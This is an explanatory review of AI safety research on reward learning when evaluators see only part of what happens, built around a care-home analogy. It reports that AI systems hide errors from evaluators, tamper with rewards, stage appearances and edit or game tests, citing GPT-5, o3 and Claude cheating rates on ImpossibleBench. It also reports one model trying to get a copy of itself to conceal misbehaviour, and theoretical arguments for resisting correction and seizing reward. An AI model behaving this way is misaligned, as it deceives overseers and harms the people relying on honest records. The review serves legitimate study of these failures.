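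In overjustification, a less familiar problem, a system wastes effort on proving that it did well. Suppose the care home manager can have a carer wake each resident every hour to sign a sheet. This rules out hidden falls, but the lost sleep lowers the residents' wellbeing by 1 point. Care with signing sheets is worth −4 and also scores −4, since the evaluator has no reason to suspect hidden falls. At q = 0.5, neglect with omissions scores −5 and care with an ordinary log scores −7.5, so training selects the signing sheets. The residents get proper care, but they would be better off if nobody woke them to sign.

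The main result, Theorem 4.5, assumes that observations are deterministic. If one policy is optimal for J but not for J_obs, and another is optimal for J_obs but not for J, then the second must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both, relative to the first.

The proof uses the fact that, for any policy, the average overestimation error minus the average underestimation error equals J_obs minus J. For the neglectful manager at q = 0.1, that is 3.6 − 0.6 = 3, which matches −1 − (−4). Compared with the caring manager, the neglectful one has a score 2.9 higher and a true value 1 lower, so the gap between its score and its true value is 3.9 wider. A wider gap requires more overestimation or less underestimation. Here, overestimation is 3.6 higher and underestimation is 0.3 lower. More overestimation together with a higher score is deceptive inflation, and less underestimation together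 with a lower true value is overjustification.

Overjustification is defined more broadly than its name suggests, so the neglectful manager also shows it without having proved anything to the evaluator. This manager has fewer quiet nights than the caring one, so the evaluator has fewer to underrate.

The conditions exclude ties. If the truly best policy shared the top score with a worse one, training could still select the worse one, but this wouldn't count as deceptive inflation, which requires a higher score. Lang and colleagues also don't claim that the two objectives always disagree, or say how much people lose when they do. An overestimated policy can still be the best one available. In one case they construct, training selects the best policy and the evaluator still overestimates it. They also assume that evaluators are more consistent than real people, which they consider optimistic,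 and they expect the problems in practice to be at least as bad.

How much an evaluator's suspicion helps depends on what a successful attempt leaves in the record. In the paper's software example, an assistant that openly attempts an installation always leaves a message, whether it succeeds or fails, so the evaluator can doubt silent logs without rating an honest assistant lower. If hiding an error carries a small penalty of 1 and the installation is likely enough to succeed to be worth trying, hiding errors stops being worthwhile once the evaluator believes a silent log has more than a five-sixths chance of concealing a failure.

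When the installation has less than a one in three chance of working, the best policy is not to try it, which leaves the log empty. Training doesn't lead to that policy at any level of suspicion. If suspicion is below five sixths, the assistant tries the installation and hides any failure. Above that, it tries openly, though it will probably fail, because not trying would look like a cover-up. Care homes resemble this case, because a night without falls leaves the fall log empty.

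### Correcting for the evaluator's blind spots

Standard training wrongly assumes that the evaluator saw everything. Developers who knew that the inspector's q was 0.1 could avoid this mistake by accounting for q. Lang and colleagues ask how much these developers could then learn from the inspector's choices.

The inspector's choices reveal only the average value of the events that share a record. In the care home, a quiet night is worth 0 and a hidden fall −10, so when q is 0.1 a clean log averages −1. An inspector who valued a quiet night at −10 and a hidden fall at +80 would also value a clean log at −1 on average, and would make the same choices. A manager trained on this second set of values would do best by letting residents fall and keeping the falls out of the log.

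Lang and colleagues call the set of undetectable changes like this one the ambiguity. They write the evaluator's belief as a matrix B, which turns the returns of courses of events into the returns the evaluator believes each observation has. Its kernel, ker B, contains every change to the returns that averages out to zero for every observation. Another matrix, Γ, turns rewards for single states into returns for whole courses of events, so its image, im Γ, contains every change that some reward on states could produce. The ambiguity is the overlap, ker B ∩ im Γ. Lang and colleagues prove in Theorem 5.2 that, when the evaluator's belief is known exactly, unlimited comparisons determine the return up to a constant and a change in this overlap. If the overlap contains only zero, the comparisons determine the best policy. Otherwise no algorithm can pick out the true return without further assumptions.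 In one of their constructed cases, some of the returns that fit the comparisons lead to worse policies than ordinary training does.

An added assumption can sometimes determine the penalty for a fall. If developers specify that an unlogged fall is as bad as a logged one, the inspector's 9-point gap must be 90% of the penalty, which is again 10. If they wrongly set q to 0.2, they would get 11.25, and care would still score higher. More generally, Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed belief causes only a limited error in the inferred return, although the limit depends on the problem and may be loose.

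Lang and colleagues tested the correction on two toy software tasks with two settings each. A simulated evaluator with known beliefs compared 28 pairs of event sequences, the program learned a reward for each state from those comparisons, and a standard algorithm computed the best policy for that reward. Ordinary training chose the wrong policy in all four settings. Training that allowed for the evaluator's beliefs chose the best policy in three, but in the fourth it still hid error messages because of the remaining ambiguity. The theory also predicted ambiguity in one of the three successes, which they attributed to luck. The method therefore worked for a reason they can explain in only two of the four settings, and the tasks had only a few states and the evaluator's beliefs were supplied exactly.

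Real evaluators' beliefs are much harder to get, because they differ from person to person and nobody forms a belief about the complete state of a building full of people. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling what people expect about the few features that matter to them, which in a care home might be falls, pain and company.

Another obstacle is that the corrected reward depends on states, so the training process needs information about a resident's fall before it can penalize the manager for it. A simulated terminal supplies that information automatically, but in a care home the manager may be the only one who knows about the fall. This is one reason researchers try to elicit what a model knows about its own record.

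### From an inspector to a learned classifier

Lang and colleagues prove their theorems for a person who compares records. They don't prove them for a learned wellbeing classifier, a model that takes in footage, notes and survey answers and returns a number, but much of the argument still applies. The equation linking the two errors to J_obs and J holds for any score that depends only on observations, provided that the score and the true value are on the same scale. Because the manager trains directly on the classifier's output, no algorithm needs to infer returns from people's choices, and observations no longer need to be deterministic.

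The classifier's training data plays the same role as the inspector's belief. Suppose developers train the classifier on records from homes where someone later established what had happened, and 10% of the clean logs in those homes hid a fall. A well-trained classifier will score a clean log at −1, which is the correct average for those homes. A new manager then trains against the classifier and learns to neglect residents and omit every fall. Its clean logs are worth −4 on average, but the classifier still scores them at −1.

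Developers could retrain the classifier on the new manager's records, and it would learn that 40% of clean logs omit a fall. But the q = 0.4 column of the table already covers this case, and neglect with omissions still ranks first there. Retraining would help more if the classifier also learned that clean logs from understaffed nights deserve less trust. If developers train the classifier on inspectors' ratings instead of established facts, it will learn the inspectors' blind spots along with their judgement.

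*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) describes a further weakness in such classifiers. In its account of feedback training, the true state includes people's beliefs, goals and emotions, but the system receives only signals such as text and clicks. A reward model that looks at one observation at a time can't distinguish situations that look the same now but have different histories. The paper proposes estimating the hidden state from the whole history, which helps only if the estimates are accurate and there is enough preference data. In a care home, a clean log is weaker evidence of a resident's wellbeing if the resident has just stopped coming to breakfast. A classifier with access to the history could learn this, but not if the manager also writes the breakfast register.

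The extension probably understates the risk in one respect. The theorems assume an evaluator that weighs possible explanations sensibly, but a learned classifier may give a high score to an input that any person would find odd, because nothing like it appeared in its training data.

### When a helpful assistant hides something

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) show in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* that an obvious safeguard, forbidding an AI system from ever reducing what people can observe, can lead to worse outcomes even when the system's goals are exactly the same as ours.

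In an assistance game, a person and an AI assistant act in the same world and receive the same payoff, but only the person knows what the payoff depends on. In the partially observable version, each of them also sees only part of the world. Because the assistant's payoff depends on the true outcome, it gains nothing from merely looking good, and this is often enough to make it open about failures. In one example, an assistant installs software that works half the time, on a machine with logging switched off. The person can then run an experiment that yields 1 if the software works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log, the experiment yields −0.5 on average, so she should decline it and get 0. With a log, she runs the experiment only when the installation succeeded, for an average of 0.5. The best assistant therefore switches logging on, although this exposes its own failed installations.

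Emmons and colleagues call an action observation-interfering if the assistant could have taken another action with the same effect on the world and the same immediate payoff, but with strictly more informative observations for the person. One signal is more informative than another if you could produce the second by blurring the first or throwing parts of it away, without knowing the state of the world.

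Sometimes the best assistant has to interfere with what a person observes. Suppose a person must pick one of ten versions of a software package. She can see which versions are available, and the assistant can see which are compatible with the rest of her system. The assistant can't send her a message, but it can remove versions from her list. The best assistant removes all the incompatible ones, and she picks any version still on the list. If the assistant left the list alone, she would have to guess, so every optimal pair of strategies in this game involves interference.

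The result is different for whole policies. If she knows that the assistant removes incompatible versions, the short list gives her information that the full list didn't. Emmons and colleagues prove that every such game has at least one optimal pair of strategies in which the assistant's policy, taken as a whole, does not interfere. Roughly, if another policy had the same effects and gave her more information, the assistant could switch to it. She could then ignore the extra information and act as before, so neither of them would lose anything.

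This guarantees only that such a pair exists, and it may be demanding for the person, who may have to know the assistant's policy in detail or use her own choices as a code. Emmons and colleagues find two further reasons for the assistant to interfere when people behave more naturally, and in both cases the interference remains even at the level of whole policies.

An assistant can alter what someone sees in order to learn what she prefers. In one example, a person picks one of two computers for a job, and the assistant will later pick others on her behalf. It makes two similar machines look like different kinds so that her choice reveals which kind she favours. This is uncomfortably close to staging, even though she benefits.

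The other reason is that people make mistakes. Suppose a person must choose between two settings for a command, one useless and the other worth either 1 or 7. A full manual gives the exact values, while a short summary identifies only the better setting. In the model, people choose less reliably when the options are close in value. With β at 1, the formula gives an average value of about 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual. The difference is small and depends on this model of error, in which the summary helps by making the stakes look uniform.

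They also ran a simulation in which a person picks one of five products and the assistant can hide some of them, with 30,000 trials for each setting. When the assistant knew nothing that the person didn't, every product it hid lowered the average payoff. The more it knew, the more hiding products helped. When the person chose almost at random, the best assistant hid four of the five products and in effect made the choice itself. It is troubling for an assistant to do this to someone it has judged incompetent, even when they share the same goals.

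A flat ban on interference would rule out a lot of useful work. Suppose an inspector has 400 pages of shift notes to read, and an AI assistant passes on only the 12 that mention falls, weight loss or medication errors. This is interference under the action-level definition. But an inspector who knows how the assistant chose the pages may learn more from those 12 than from skimming all 400.

Most of the downside disappears if the assistant can add information instead of removing it. Emmons and colleagues prove that if the assistant can send the person unlimited messages, some optimal pair of strategies involves no interfering actions. The assistant could put its 12 pages on top and leave the other 388 underneath. Emmons and colleagues still expect interference to matter in practice, because messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them.

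This doesn't excuse the care home manager that omits falls, because Emmons and colleagues study assistants rewarded for the true outcome, while the manager is rewarded for the inspector's score. A single missing page looks the same in both cases, so the inspector can't tell why it was left out. The case for a strict ban is therefore strongest for records that determine the system's own reward. A system that only prepares reading for someone else's decision could have more freedom, provided the reader knows how it filters and can get the originals.

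To work, even the narrower ban would have to name the records it protects. An action counts as interference only if an alternative has the same effect on the world. If the fall log is part of the world, as it is in the worked example, leaving out an entry has a different effect from writing it, so the omission does not count as interference.

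## Agents that can change what the evaluator receives

An AI managing a care home can learn to leave falls out of the log because logs without falls scored better in training, even if it doesn't know that an inspector reads them. Theorists have also studied more capable agents that work out how their score reaches them and act on that channel directly. The theorists' conclusions are mostly pessimistic, but they depend on assumptions that real systems may not meet. Evidence from real systems is newer, and nearly all of it comes from computer programming.

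### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) imagined a "delusion box" that sits between the world and an agent's senses and can turn incoming signals into any others. At each step, the agent acts on the world and writes the box's program, which at first passes everything through unchanged.

The agents are versions of AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every environment a computer program could produce and chooses the action with the highest expected utility. No real computer could run AIXI, but researchers can use it to work out what a perfect planner would do.

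The first agent maximizes its reward, a number between 0 and 1 that arrives along with its other observations. It programs the box to report 1 forever, and it doesn't need to be sure that the box exists to do this. Let P be the probability it gives to having a box, and r the average reward it expects without using one. Using the box gets it at least P on average, and leaving the box alone gets it at most P × r + (1 − P). The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, when P exceeds 1/(2 − r). This threshold is two-thirds if r is 0.5 and about 91% if r is 0.9, so an agent that does well by honest work may wait longer, but it will still use the box once it is sure enough.

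Two other agents also use the box. One has a goal defined by what it observes, so it feeds itself the observations that count as success. The other earns credit for predicting its next observation, so it feeds itself something very predictable. Both stop observing the world as a result, whereas the reward maximizer can overwrite only its reward and keep reading everything else. It is like a care home manager who keeps accurate records but sends doctored ones to the inspector.

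Only the fourth agent, which tries to learn as much as possible about its environment, avoids relying on the box, because it learns nothing from signals it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau conclude that such an agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. But if it managed a care home, it would watch the residents closely and have no stake in whether they were comfortable.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and rewrite the agent's program. In the simple case they analyze, the reward maximizer now behaves just like an agent whose only aim is to keep its code intact, because only a change to its code can lower its reward. A manager in this position would have no reason to look after the residents and a strong reason to stop anyone from correcting it. Ring and Orseau call these results "statements" and support them with "arguments", giving proofs only where they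 could find them. The result about keeping code intact also assumes that the program can change in only one way.

### When the reward misreports the world

An agent can also come across a faulty reward without planning to. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a real agent that learned to score highly in a boat-racing game by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, while losing every race. The paper also gives an invented example, in which a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reward.

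They describe both cases with a corruption function, which takes the agent's situation and the true reward and returns the reward the agent observes. The two rewards are equal in most situations, but in the shower the observed reward is 1 whatever the true reward is. They measure failure by regret, which is how much less true reward an agent gets than one that knows exactly which world it is in.

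Their "no free lunch" theorem assumes that any combination of true reward function and corruption function is possible. Every world then has a mirror image, in which a true reward of r becomes 1 − r and the corruption changes to match, so the agent observes the same rewards in both. Residents with clean logs are doing well in one world and suffering in its mirror image. The manager sees identical ratings, so it acts identically, and whatever it gains in one world it loses in the other. The worst-case regret of any policy is therefore at least half that of the worst policy.

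The theorem depends heavily on its assumption. Everitt and colleagues call the result unsurprising, because observed and true rewards have no connection if there are no limits on how the reward can be corrupted. The theorem is still useful because it shows that more ratings from the same channel can't replace knowing how that channel fails.

The difficulty persists even if the agent can reach every state and stay there, good states are plentiful, and only a few states have corrupt rewards. Everitt and colleagues construct cases that meet these conditions where an agent still does almost as badly as possible, even if it aims for the true reward and treats the observed one only as evidence. With ten states that might be corrupt, its worst-case loss approaches 0.9 per step, when the most it could earn is 1. This happens because the agent learns about each state only by being in it, so when a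 corrupt state shows a high reward, the agent gets no evidence that the reward is false.

They propose decoupled feedback, in which the agent can learn about one state while it is in another. If at most q states are corrupt, the agent can establish the true reward of any state it hears about from more than 2q states, because the majority will be right. Hearing about it from one state known to be safe is also enough. If at most one source of news about a resident were corrupt, three sources would be enough. But a manager that benefits from good news has a reason to corrupt a second source, and if it could, the two corrupt sources would outvote the honest one.

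### Tampering with the input or with the function

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* treats all these errors alike. Two years later, *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguished two ways an agent can interfere with its reward. It can tamper with the reward function, which is the program that turns information into a score, or with the input, which is the information itself. A manager tampers with the function if it edits the rating formula so that falls no longer count, and with the input if it replays old footage.

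They analyze both with causal diagrams, in which an arrow from one thing to another means that the first can affect the second. For the care home, three chains of arrows lead from the manager's action to its rating:

- action → residents' condition → record → rating
- action → how faithfully the record reflects the residents → record → rating
- action → rating formula → rating

The designers want the manager to use the first chain. The second is input tampering and the third is function tampering, and neither passes through the residents. A diagram like this can prove that an incentive is absent, because without a chain the manager has nothing to gain. But a chain doesn't guarantee an incentive, since a formula might, for example, ignore the part of the record that the manager can change.

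In their example of input tampering, an agent in a small grid sees only four squares at a time and earns reward for the diamonds it sees in a goal area. Stepping on a special square adds a fake diamond to its view, like a picture taped to a camera lens. The agent earns the most reward by covering all four squares of its view with fakes and walking to the goal area.

Their definition of input tampering concerns the link between observations and whatever matters for the task. Holding a picture in front of a working camera therefore counts, even though the camera films the picture accurately. By the same reasoning, moving the liveliest residents into the day room would also count, so the definition covers much of what this report calls staging.

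An agent that relies on the same observations as its reward function has some reason not to alter them, because false observations would mislead the agent too. That reason disappears when the two receive separate observations, as a care home manager and an inspector do.

The remedies differ as well. For function tampering, the agent can judge its future plans by its current reward function, so that it gains nothing by changing the function later. This doesn't prevent input tampering, because a doctored record would still score highly under the current function. For input tampering, Everitt and colleagues develop Bill Hibbard's idea of basing the reward on the agent's belief about the world instead of on its observations. If the manager knows that a resident fell, leaving the fall out of the log would not improve its score.

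Rewarding the manager based on its beliefs works only if the reward function can decode those beliefs correctly and the manager's observations sometimes reveal the facts. Otherwise, the manager might score well by holding beliefs that the reward function decodes incorrectly.

### Testing what the reward tracks

Everitt and colleagues describe what an agent could gain from tampering. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an advanced agent would discover this for itself. When we send a large reward to show that something in the world pleases us, the agent may conclude that we were pleased by the sending of the reward. No observation can refute this, because the agent observes our approval only through rewards.

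Suppose a manager is considering whether its rating depends on how the residents are doing or on what the record shows. Both explanations predict the same rating on ordinary nights, so the manager could work honestly for years without learning which is right. It could find out by deliberately leaving something out of the record once. If the rating follows the record, the manager learns that it can get a good rating without looking after anyone.

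The test can be worthwhile even if the manager thinks it will probably fail. Suppose, for illustration, that honest work earns 0.7 a night, while a doctored record earns 1 if the rating follows the record and 0 if it doesn't. The manager thinks there is a 10% chance that the rating follows the record. The test night then loses 0.6 on average, and each later night gains 0.03 on average, because there is a 10% chance of earning an extra 0.3. The test is therefore worth it if more than 20 nights remain after it. A manager that planned only a week ahead would not run the test. Such short-sightedness, or myopia, is one of the remedies that Cohen and colleagues discuss, though they have concerns about all of them.

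The argument depends on several assumptions about the agent and its surroundings:

- The agent is at least as good as a person at thinking up explanations of its environment, so it occurs to it that the rating might follow the record.
- It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands what a test is worth.
- It has no strong built-in bias towards the explanation its designers intended.
- A test costs little, whichever explanation is true.
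- Its possible actions are varied enough that some sequence of them would give it control of its reward.
- If it is possible to defeat the people who would stop it, it probably can.

A manager that writes its own fall log easily meets the fourth and fifth assumptions. The last assumption matters most for a much larger claim, which Cohen and Hutter make in an article for The Decoder, that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. That claim requires an agent able to overcome everyone who might interfere with its reward, which is far harder than doctoring a log.

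### Does a trained system pursue reward?

Alex Turner (2022), writing as TurnTrout, disputes the argument's more basic assumption that the agent is trying to get reward. He argues that reward changes a system's habits during training but usually doesn't become its goal. If a robot gets a reward whenever it puts rubbish in a bin, training strengthens whatever computations led it to the bin, and these may have nothing to do with reward.

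If the robot later finds out that a person delivers its reward by pressing a button, it could seize the button. But a robot that cares about clearing up rubbish has a good reason not to, because seizing the button would train it to press buttons and the rubbish would stay on the floor. Turner also compares training to evolution, which selected for passing on genes but did not produce creatures that care about that above all else.

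He limits the argument to model-free policy gradients, a common family of methods that adjust a system directly towards actions that led to reward. He accepts that AIXI would seize its reward but denies that real training produces anything like it. The writer Gwern replied that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms, according to the forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target*. The question asks for proofs or experiments to settle the matter.

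In an undated follow-up, Turner says he finds reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, partly because language models already know what reward is before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen thoughts about it. He still doesn't expect standard training to produce a system that reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. As evidence, he cites an Anthropic experiment in which a model that was gradually nudged towards rewriting its own reward function did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

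The objection considerably weakens the argument of Cohen and colleagues, because their agent has to value reward enough to run a test for it. It applies much less to the fall log, because training strengthens omissions that raise J_obs, the average believed return, whether or not the manager thinks about reward. In his essay, Turner agrees that an AI that happens to press its reward button early in training would press it more often afterwards, and he recommends keeping the button out of reach. A manager that writes its own log has the equivalent of that button from the first night, because it can leave falls out.

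### What trained systems have done

In an early case from 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had people compare short videos of a simulated robot hand, and used those comparisons to train it to grasp an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it only looked as if it was grasping. The videos were genuine, so this was a case of staging. The researchers then added lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

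The hand did not need to understand cameras. Training had a similar effect in a later simulation, where an agent learned to block the camera monitoring it.

Language models that write code provide far more evidence, because a model can often open and edit the tests that grade its program. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, measured how often models exploit this access. The researchers took tasks from LiveCodeBench, a collection of self-contained programming problems, and SWE-bench, which asks for repairs to real software spread over many files. They had a language model change the tests to contradict the task descriptions. In one task, the correct answer was 2 but the changed test required 3.

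In the "one-off" version of SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench, one test expects a wrong answer. In the "conflicting" version, two tests demand different answers to the same question. The researchers told the models to follow the description and not to modify the tests. A program that follows the description can't pass, so any pass shows that the model altered the tests or wrote code that treats them as special cases. The researchers discarded the altered SWE-bench tasks that an honest program, or no change at all, could pass. They did not check the LiveCodeBench tasks this way because that collection has no standard solutions.

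OpenAI's GPT-5 had a very different cheating rate depending on the tasks and instructions:

| Tasks | Condition | GPT-5's cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, one-off | Strict instructions | 76% |
| SWE-bench, conflicting | Strict instructions | 54% |
| SWE-bench, conflicting | Looser instructions | 66% |
| SWE-bench, conflicting | Strict instructions, with the option to stop and flag the task for a person | 9% |
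| LiveCodeBench, one-off | Strict instructions | 2.9% |
| LiveCodeBench, conflicting | Loosest instructions | 92% |
| LiveCodeBench, conflicting | Strict instructions | 1% |

The loosest instructions asked the model to pass all the tests without modifying them, while the strictest told it to stop and explain if a test was wrong. Stricter instructions had less effect on another OpenAI model, o3, which still cheated 33% of the time under the strictest version. The option to flag a task reduced o3's cheating rate from 49% to 12% on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks but had much less effect on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated about half the time without that option.

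More capable models generally cheated more, although Anthropic's newer models cheated less than its older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Giving models several attempts, with feedback on the tests they had failed, raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%.

Hiding the tests almost eliminated cheating, but the models did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only avoided that loss and stopped models from editing them, but models could still write code for the special cases. Zhong and colleagues also had language models look for cheating in the transcripts. These monitors caught 86 to 89% of the cases on LiveCodeBench but only 42 to 65% on the more complicated SWE-bench tasks.

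These rates describe what models do when honest work can't succeed, not how often the same models cheat on tasks they could solve. The closest parallel in a care home would be a target no manager could meet, such as zero falls with half the usual staff.

Models also cheat in ordinary evaluations, where nobody has made the task impossible. In late 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, collected several cases on a background page published by its parent agency, NIST. The testing organisation METR saw models modify tests or scoring code. Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online, and their scores fell by about 15% when it blocked Hugging Face, a website that hosts many benchmarks. Users of a version of SWE-bench found agents searching a project's history for the later, repaired code.

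CAISI defines cheating here by what the evaluator intended to measure, not by whether the model broke a stated rule or should have known better. CAISI adds that cheating makes comparisons unfair to models that respect the evaluator's intent. Nursing homes that reported their falls were at the same disadvantage when compared with homes that left theirs out.

METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and the result depended heavily on how it counted cheating. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. The model's detected cheating rate was higher than that of any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. Counting cheating as failure, as METR normally does, gave a horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting it as success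 gave over 270 hours. Leaving out the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, but the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours because no data remained for several of the long tasks.

The highest estimate is at least 23 times the lowest, though all come from the same runs. METR doesn't consider any of them robust, and it judges that the model is not far ahead of its rivals, based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend. Its three methods differ only in how they treat the cheating METR noticed, so any cheating it missed would count as success under all three.

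METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved so openly, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. METR would worry more about a future model with far fewer visible faults, because that model might have learned to evade detection. In one incident that OpenAI reported, the model had already tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour.

A further complication is that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post. METR says their review did not change its conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on confidential information.

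### From code to care

None of these experiments involved people's wellbeing. No published experiment seems to have given an agent control of the records that reach a wellbeing evaluator, so nobody has measured how often an agent would falsify them.

The coding results show that current systems will sometimes alter or get around the instrument that grades them, even when instructed not to modify it. The nearest equivalent in a care home is a text file that the manager can edit, such as the fall log or the shift notes. The results are weaker evidence about doctored footage and almost no evidence about staging, which would require staff and residents to cooperate.

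These rates are not reliable estimates for care homes. GPT-5's rate fell from 92% to 1% on the same tasks when the instructions changed, so a rate measured under one set of instructions may not hold under another, even within programming. Developers also use a lot of reinforcement learning on software tasks, and NIST notes that this training may have given models chances to learn to exploit loopholes. A model with no such training in care work might falsify records less often.

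There is also reason to expect the opposite. Zhong and colleagues knew that any passing program had cheated, because they had made honest success impossible. An inspector can never be certain that a clean log was falsified. Training on the inspector's ratings would therefore be more likely to reward cheating than training on a carefully checked coding exercise.

A direct test would not be difficult to build. Researchers could simulate a home in which they know about every fall, let an agent assign the staff and write the log, and reward it based on ratings from a model trained to grade as inspectors do. They could then count the falls missing from the log. They could also vary whether the agent writes the log itself, whether good care can reach the target rating, and whether the agent can report that the target is out of reach. The last variation deserves particular attention because the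 option to flag a task substantially reduced cheating by GPT-5 and o3.

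## Asking the system what it knows about its own record

When a care home manager leaves a fall out of the log, the manager may be the only one who knows it happened. An inspector who distrusts the log could ask the manager whether anyone fell, but could check the answer only against records the manager writes. A system trained on inspectors' ratings may also learn to give whatever answer gets a high rating.

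In a 2021 paper, Christiano and colleagues called the task of getting an honest answer "eliciting latent knowledge", or ELK. Latent knowledge means facts that a model uses to make predictions but does not report. They looked for a training method that would work however the model reasons internally, but for every method they considered, they could describe a case in which it failed.

### The vault and its predictor

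The paper's main example is the SmartVault, a building that guards a diamond with many sensors and mechanical devices. The owner can watch the diamond through a camera but doesn't know how to operate the devices, so an AI system does it. As in the paper's opening example, one part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show, and another part searches for the actions whose forecast people would rate best.

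People can follow some of these sequences, but many are too complicated, so people can judge them only by the forecast. One sequence might trap a robber, and another might let the robber swap the diamond for a fake that looks the same on camera. A care home manager could plan the same way, by forecasting the footage, log and questionnaires each staff rota would produce and choosing the rota with the best-looking forecast.

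The predictor is worth questioning because it is accurate. As an example, Christiano and colleagues assume that it reasons with a Bayes net, a network of quantities in which arrows run from each quantity to those that depend on it. The quantities might include whether the diamond is in the room and the voltage on a wire. Given the footage so far and the planned actions, the predictor calculates how likely each value of every other quantity is, and uses the result to predict the future footage. Suppose it forecasts a diamond on camera because a robber is going to tamper with the camera. The tampering must then be represented somewhere in those calculations. A real neural network would be much messier, but a reliable forecast of faked footage still has to come from something inside it that corresponds to the faking.

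This argument is limited because a predictor needs to represent a fact only if the fact affects what it has to predict. If a care home manager always leaves falls out of the log, and the predictor only has to forecast the log, it can correctly forecast "no falls" every night without any information about whether anyone fell. There would then be nothing to elicit. Christiano and colleagues do not formally define knowledge, but one of their informal signs that a model has knowledge of a fact is that the fact matters to how well the model does its task. A predictor that also had to forecast the next day's footage would do better if it kept track of falls, because someone with a bruised hip walks differently or misses breakfast. It would therefore make sense to question the predictor that has to forecast the widest range of things.

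### Two reporters with the same score

To question the predictor, developers attach a second output to it, which Christiano and colleagues call the reporter. The reporter has access to the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions asked in ordinary language.

Nobody can write reliable training answers for plans that nobody understands, so the obvious method starts with plans people can follow. A weak AI runs the vault, and any tampering it attempts is easy to see. People watch what happens and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?", and training adjusts the reporter until its answers match theirs. Developers then ask the reporter about the complicated plans. They hope its answers will still be accurate, because the predictor has already computed what happens and the most natural way for the reporter to answer is to put that into words.

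A reporter that does this is called a direct translator. The predictor might, for example, keep track of what is at each point in space. The direct translator searches those points for the diamond and translates its location into "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag".

The same training could also produce a human simulator, a reporter that uses only the actions and the forecast footage to work out what a person who saw them would conclude. If an inspector asks whether a resident is hurt, a human simulator in effect answers whether a reviewer of the footage would think so.

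| What happens | What the reviewer sees | Direct translator: is she hurt? | Human simulator: is she hurt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The resident sleeps soundly | An ordinary night | No | No |
| She falls and is hurt in front of the corridor camera | A fall | Yes | Yes |
| She falls and is hurt, and the manager cuts the footage clumsily | A clock that jumps, and a limp the next morning | Yes | Yes |
| She falls and is hurt, and the manager replaces the footage perfectly | An ordinary night | Yes | No |

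Training can use only the kinds of night in the first three rows, because a person would label the last one incorrectly. Both reporters answer every training question correctly, so the data don't determine which one training will find. Yet the last row is the reason developers want a reporter. If they then used a human simulator to screen the manager's plans, the search would still favour plans with perfect fake footage.

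Mistakes in the labels make training favour the human simulator. Suppose people label 10,000 nights and get 20 wrong. The direct translator gives the true answer for all 10,000, but training counts 20 as errors. A human simulator that models the labellers well makes the same 20 mistakes and gets a perfect score. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) explains training as a search for a rule that fits the examples. After one wrong label, "tell the truth" no longer fits them all, but "tell people what they believe" does.

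Christiano and colleagues think developers could manage such errors. Training could penalize an answer only when a person is confident that another answer is better. An AI critic could point out how the labeller might be mistaken, so that people leave out the doubtful cases. A reporter trained on only 10,000 examples could also tolerate any error rate well below one in 10,000. They set the issue aside because both reporters fit the labels equally well even when the labels are perfect, and they expect that problem to be harder to solve. Their ranking of the two problems suits their example of protecting a diamond better than it suits assessing residents, because a reviewer can be confident and wrong about the pain of someone with dementia who no longer complains, and a human simulator can easily copy a mistake that reviewers make consistently.

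### Better labels

Christiano and colleagues test ideas with a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training method. The breaker describes a possible world, including how the predictor and the people in it reason, and a bad reporter that the method might produce there. The builder can argue that this world is inconsistent or that training would still find the good reporter. If the argument fails, the builder has to propose something else. The breaker only has to show that the reporter would give a clearly wrong answer to a plain question when the predictor had the information to do better, not that the world is likely.

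After the breaker's first counterexample, which is the human simulator, the builder tries to get labels from someone who knows more than the observers. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels what really happened. In a care home, a carer and a volunteer could stage a fall and doctor the record so well that their colleagues see nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates an ordinary reviewer would miss the fall, while a direct translator would report it.

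The breaker replies with a reporter that imitates an extraordinarily thorough reviewer. Suppose a person could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera software, and the operator uses number 9. An ordinary reviewer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing. The thorough one checks all hundred and finds it. This reporter passes every test the operator can set, but it misses a trick that relies on physics people don't understand.

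People could learn more physics with AI assistants that run experiments and explain the results. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that these assistants are honest, though making them honest is an unsolved problem. Even with honest assistants, training a neural network may take far less computation than acquiring the same knowledge through any process that people can follow. Assistants that could teach us everything the vault's AI has learned might therefore take much more computation to train than the vault's AI did. They count this as a failure because they want a safe system to cost little more than an unsafe one, so that developers have no economic reason to build the unsafe one.

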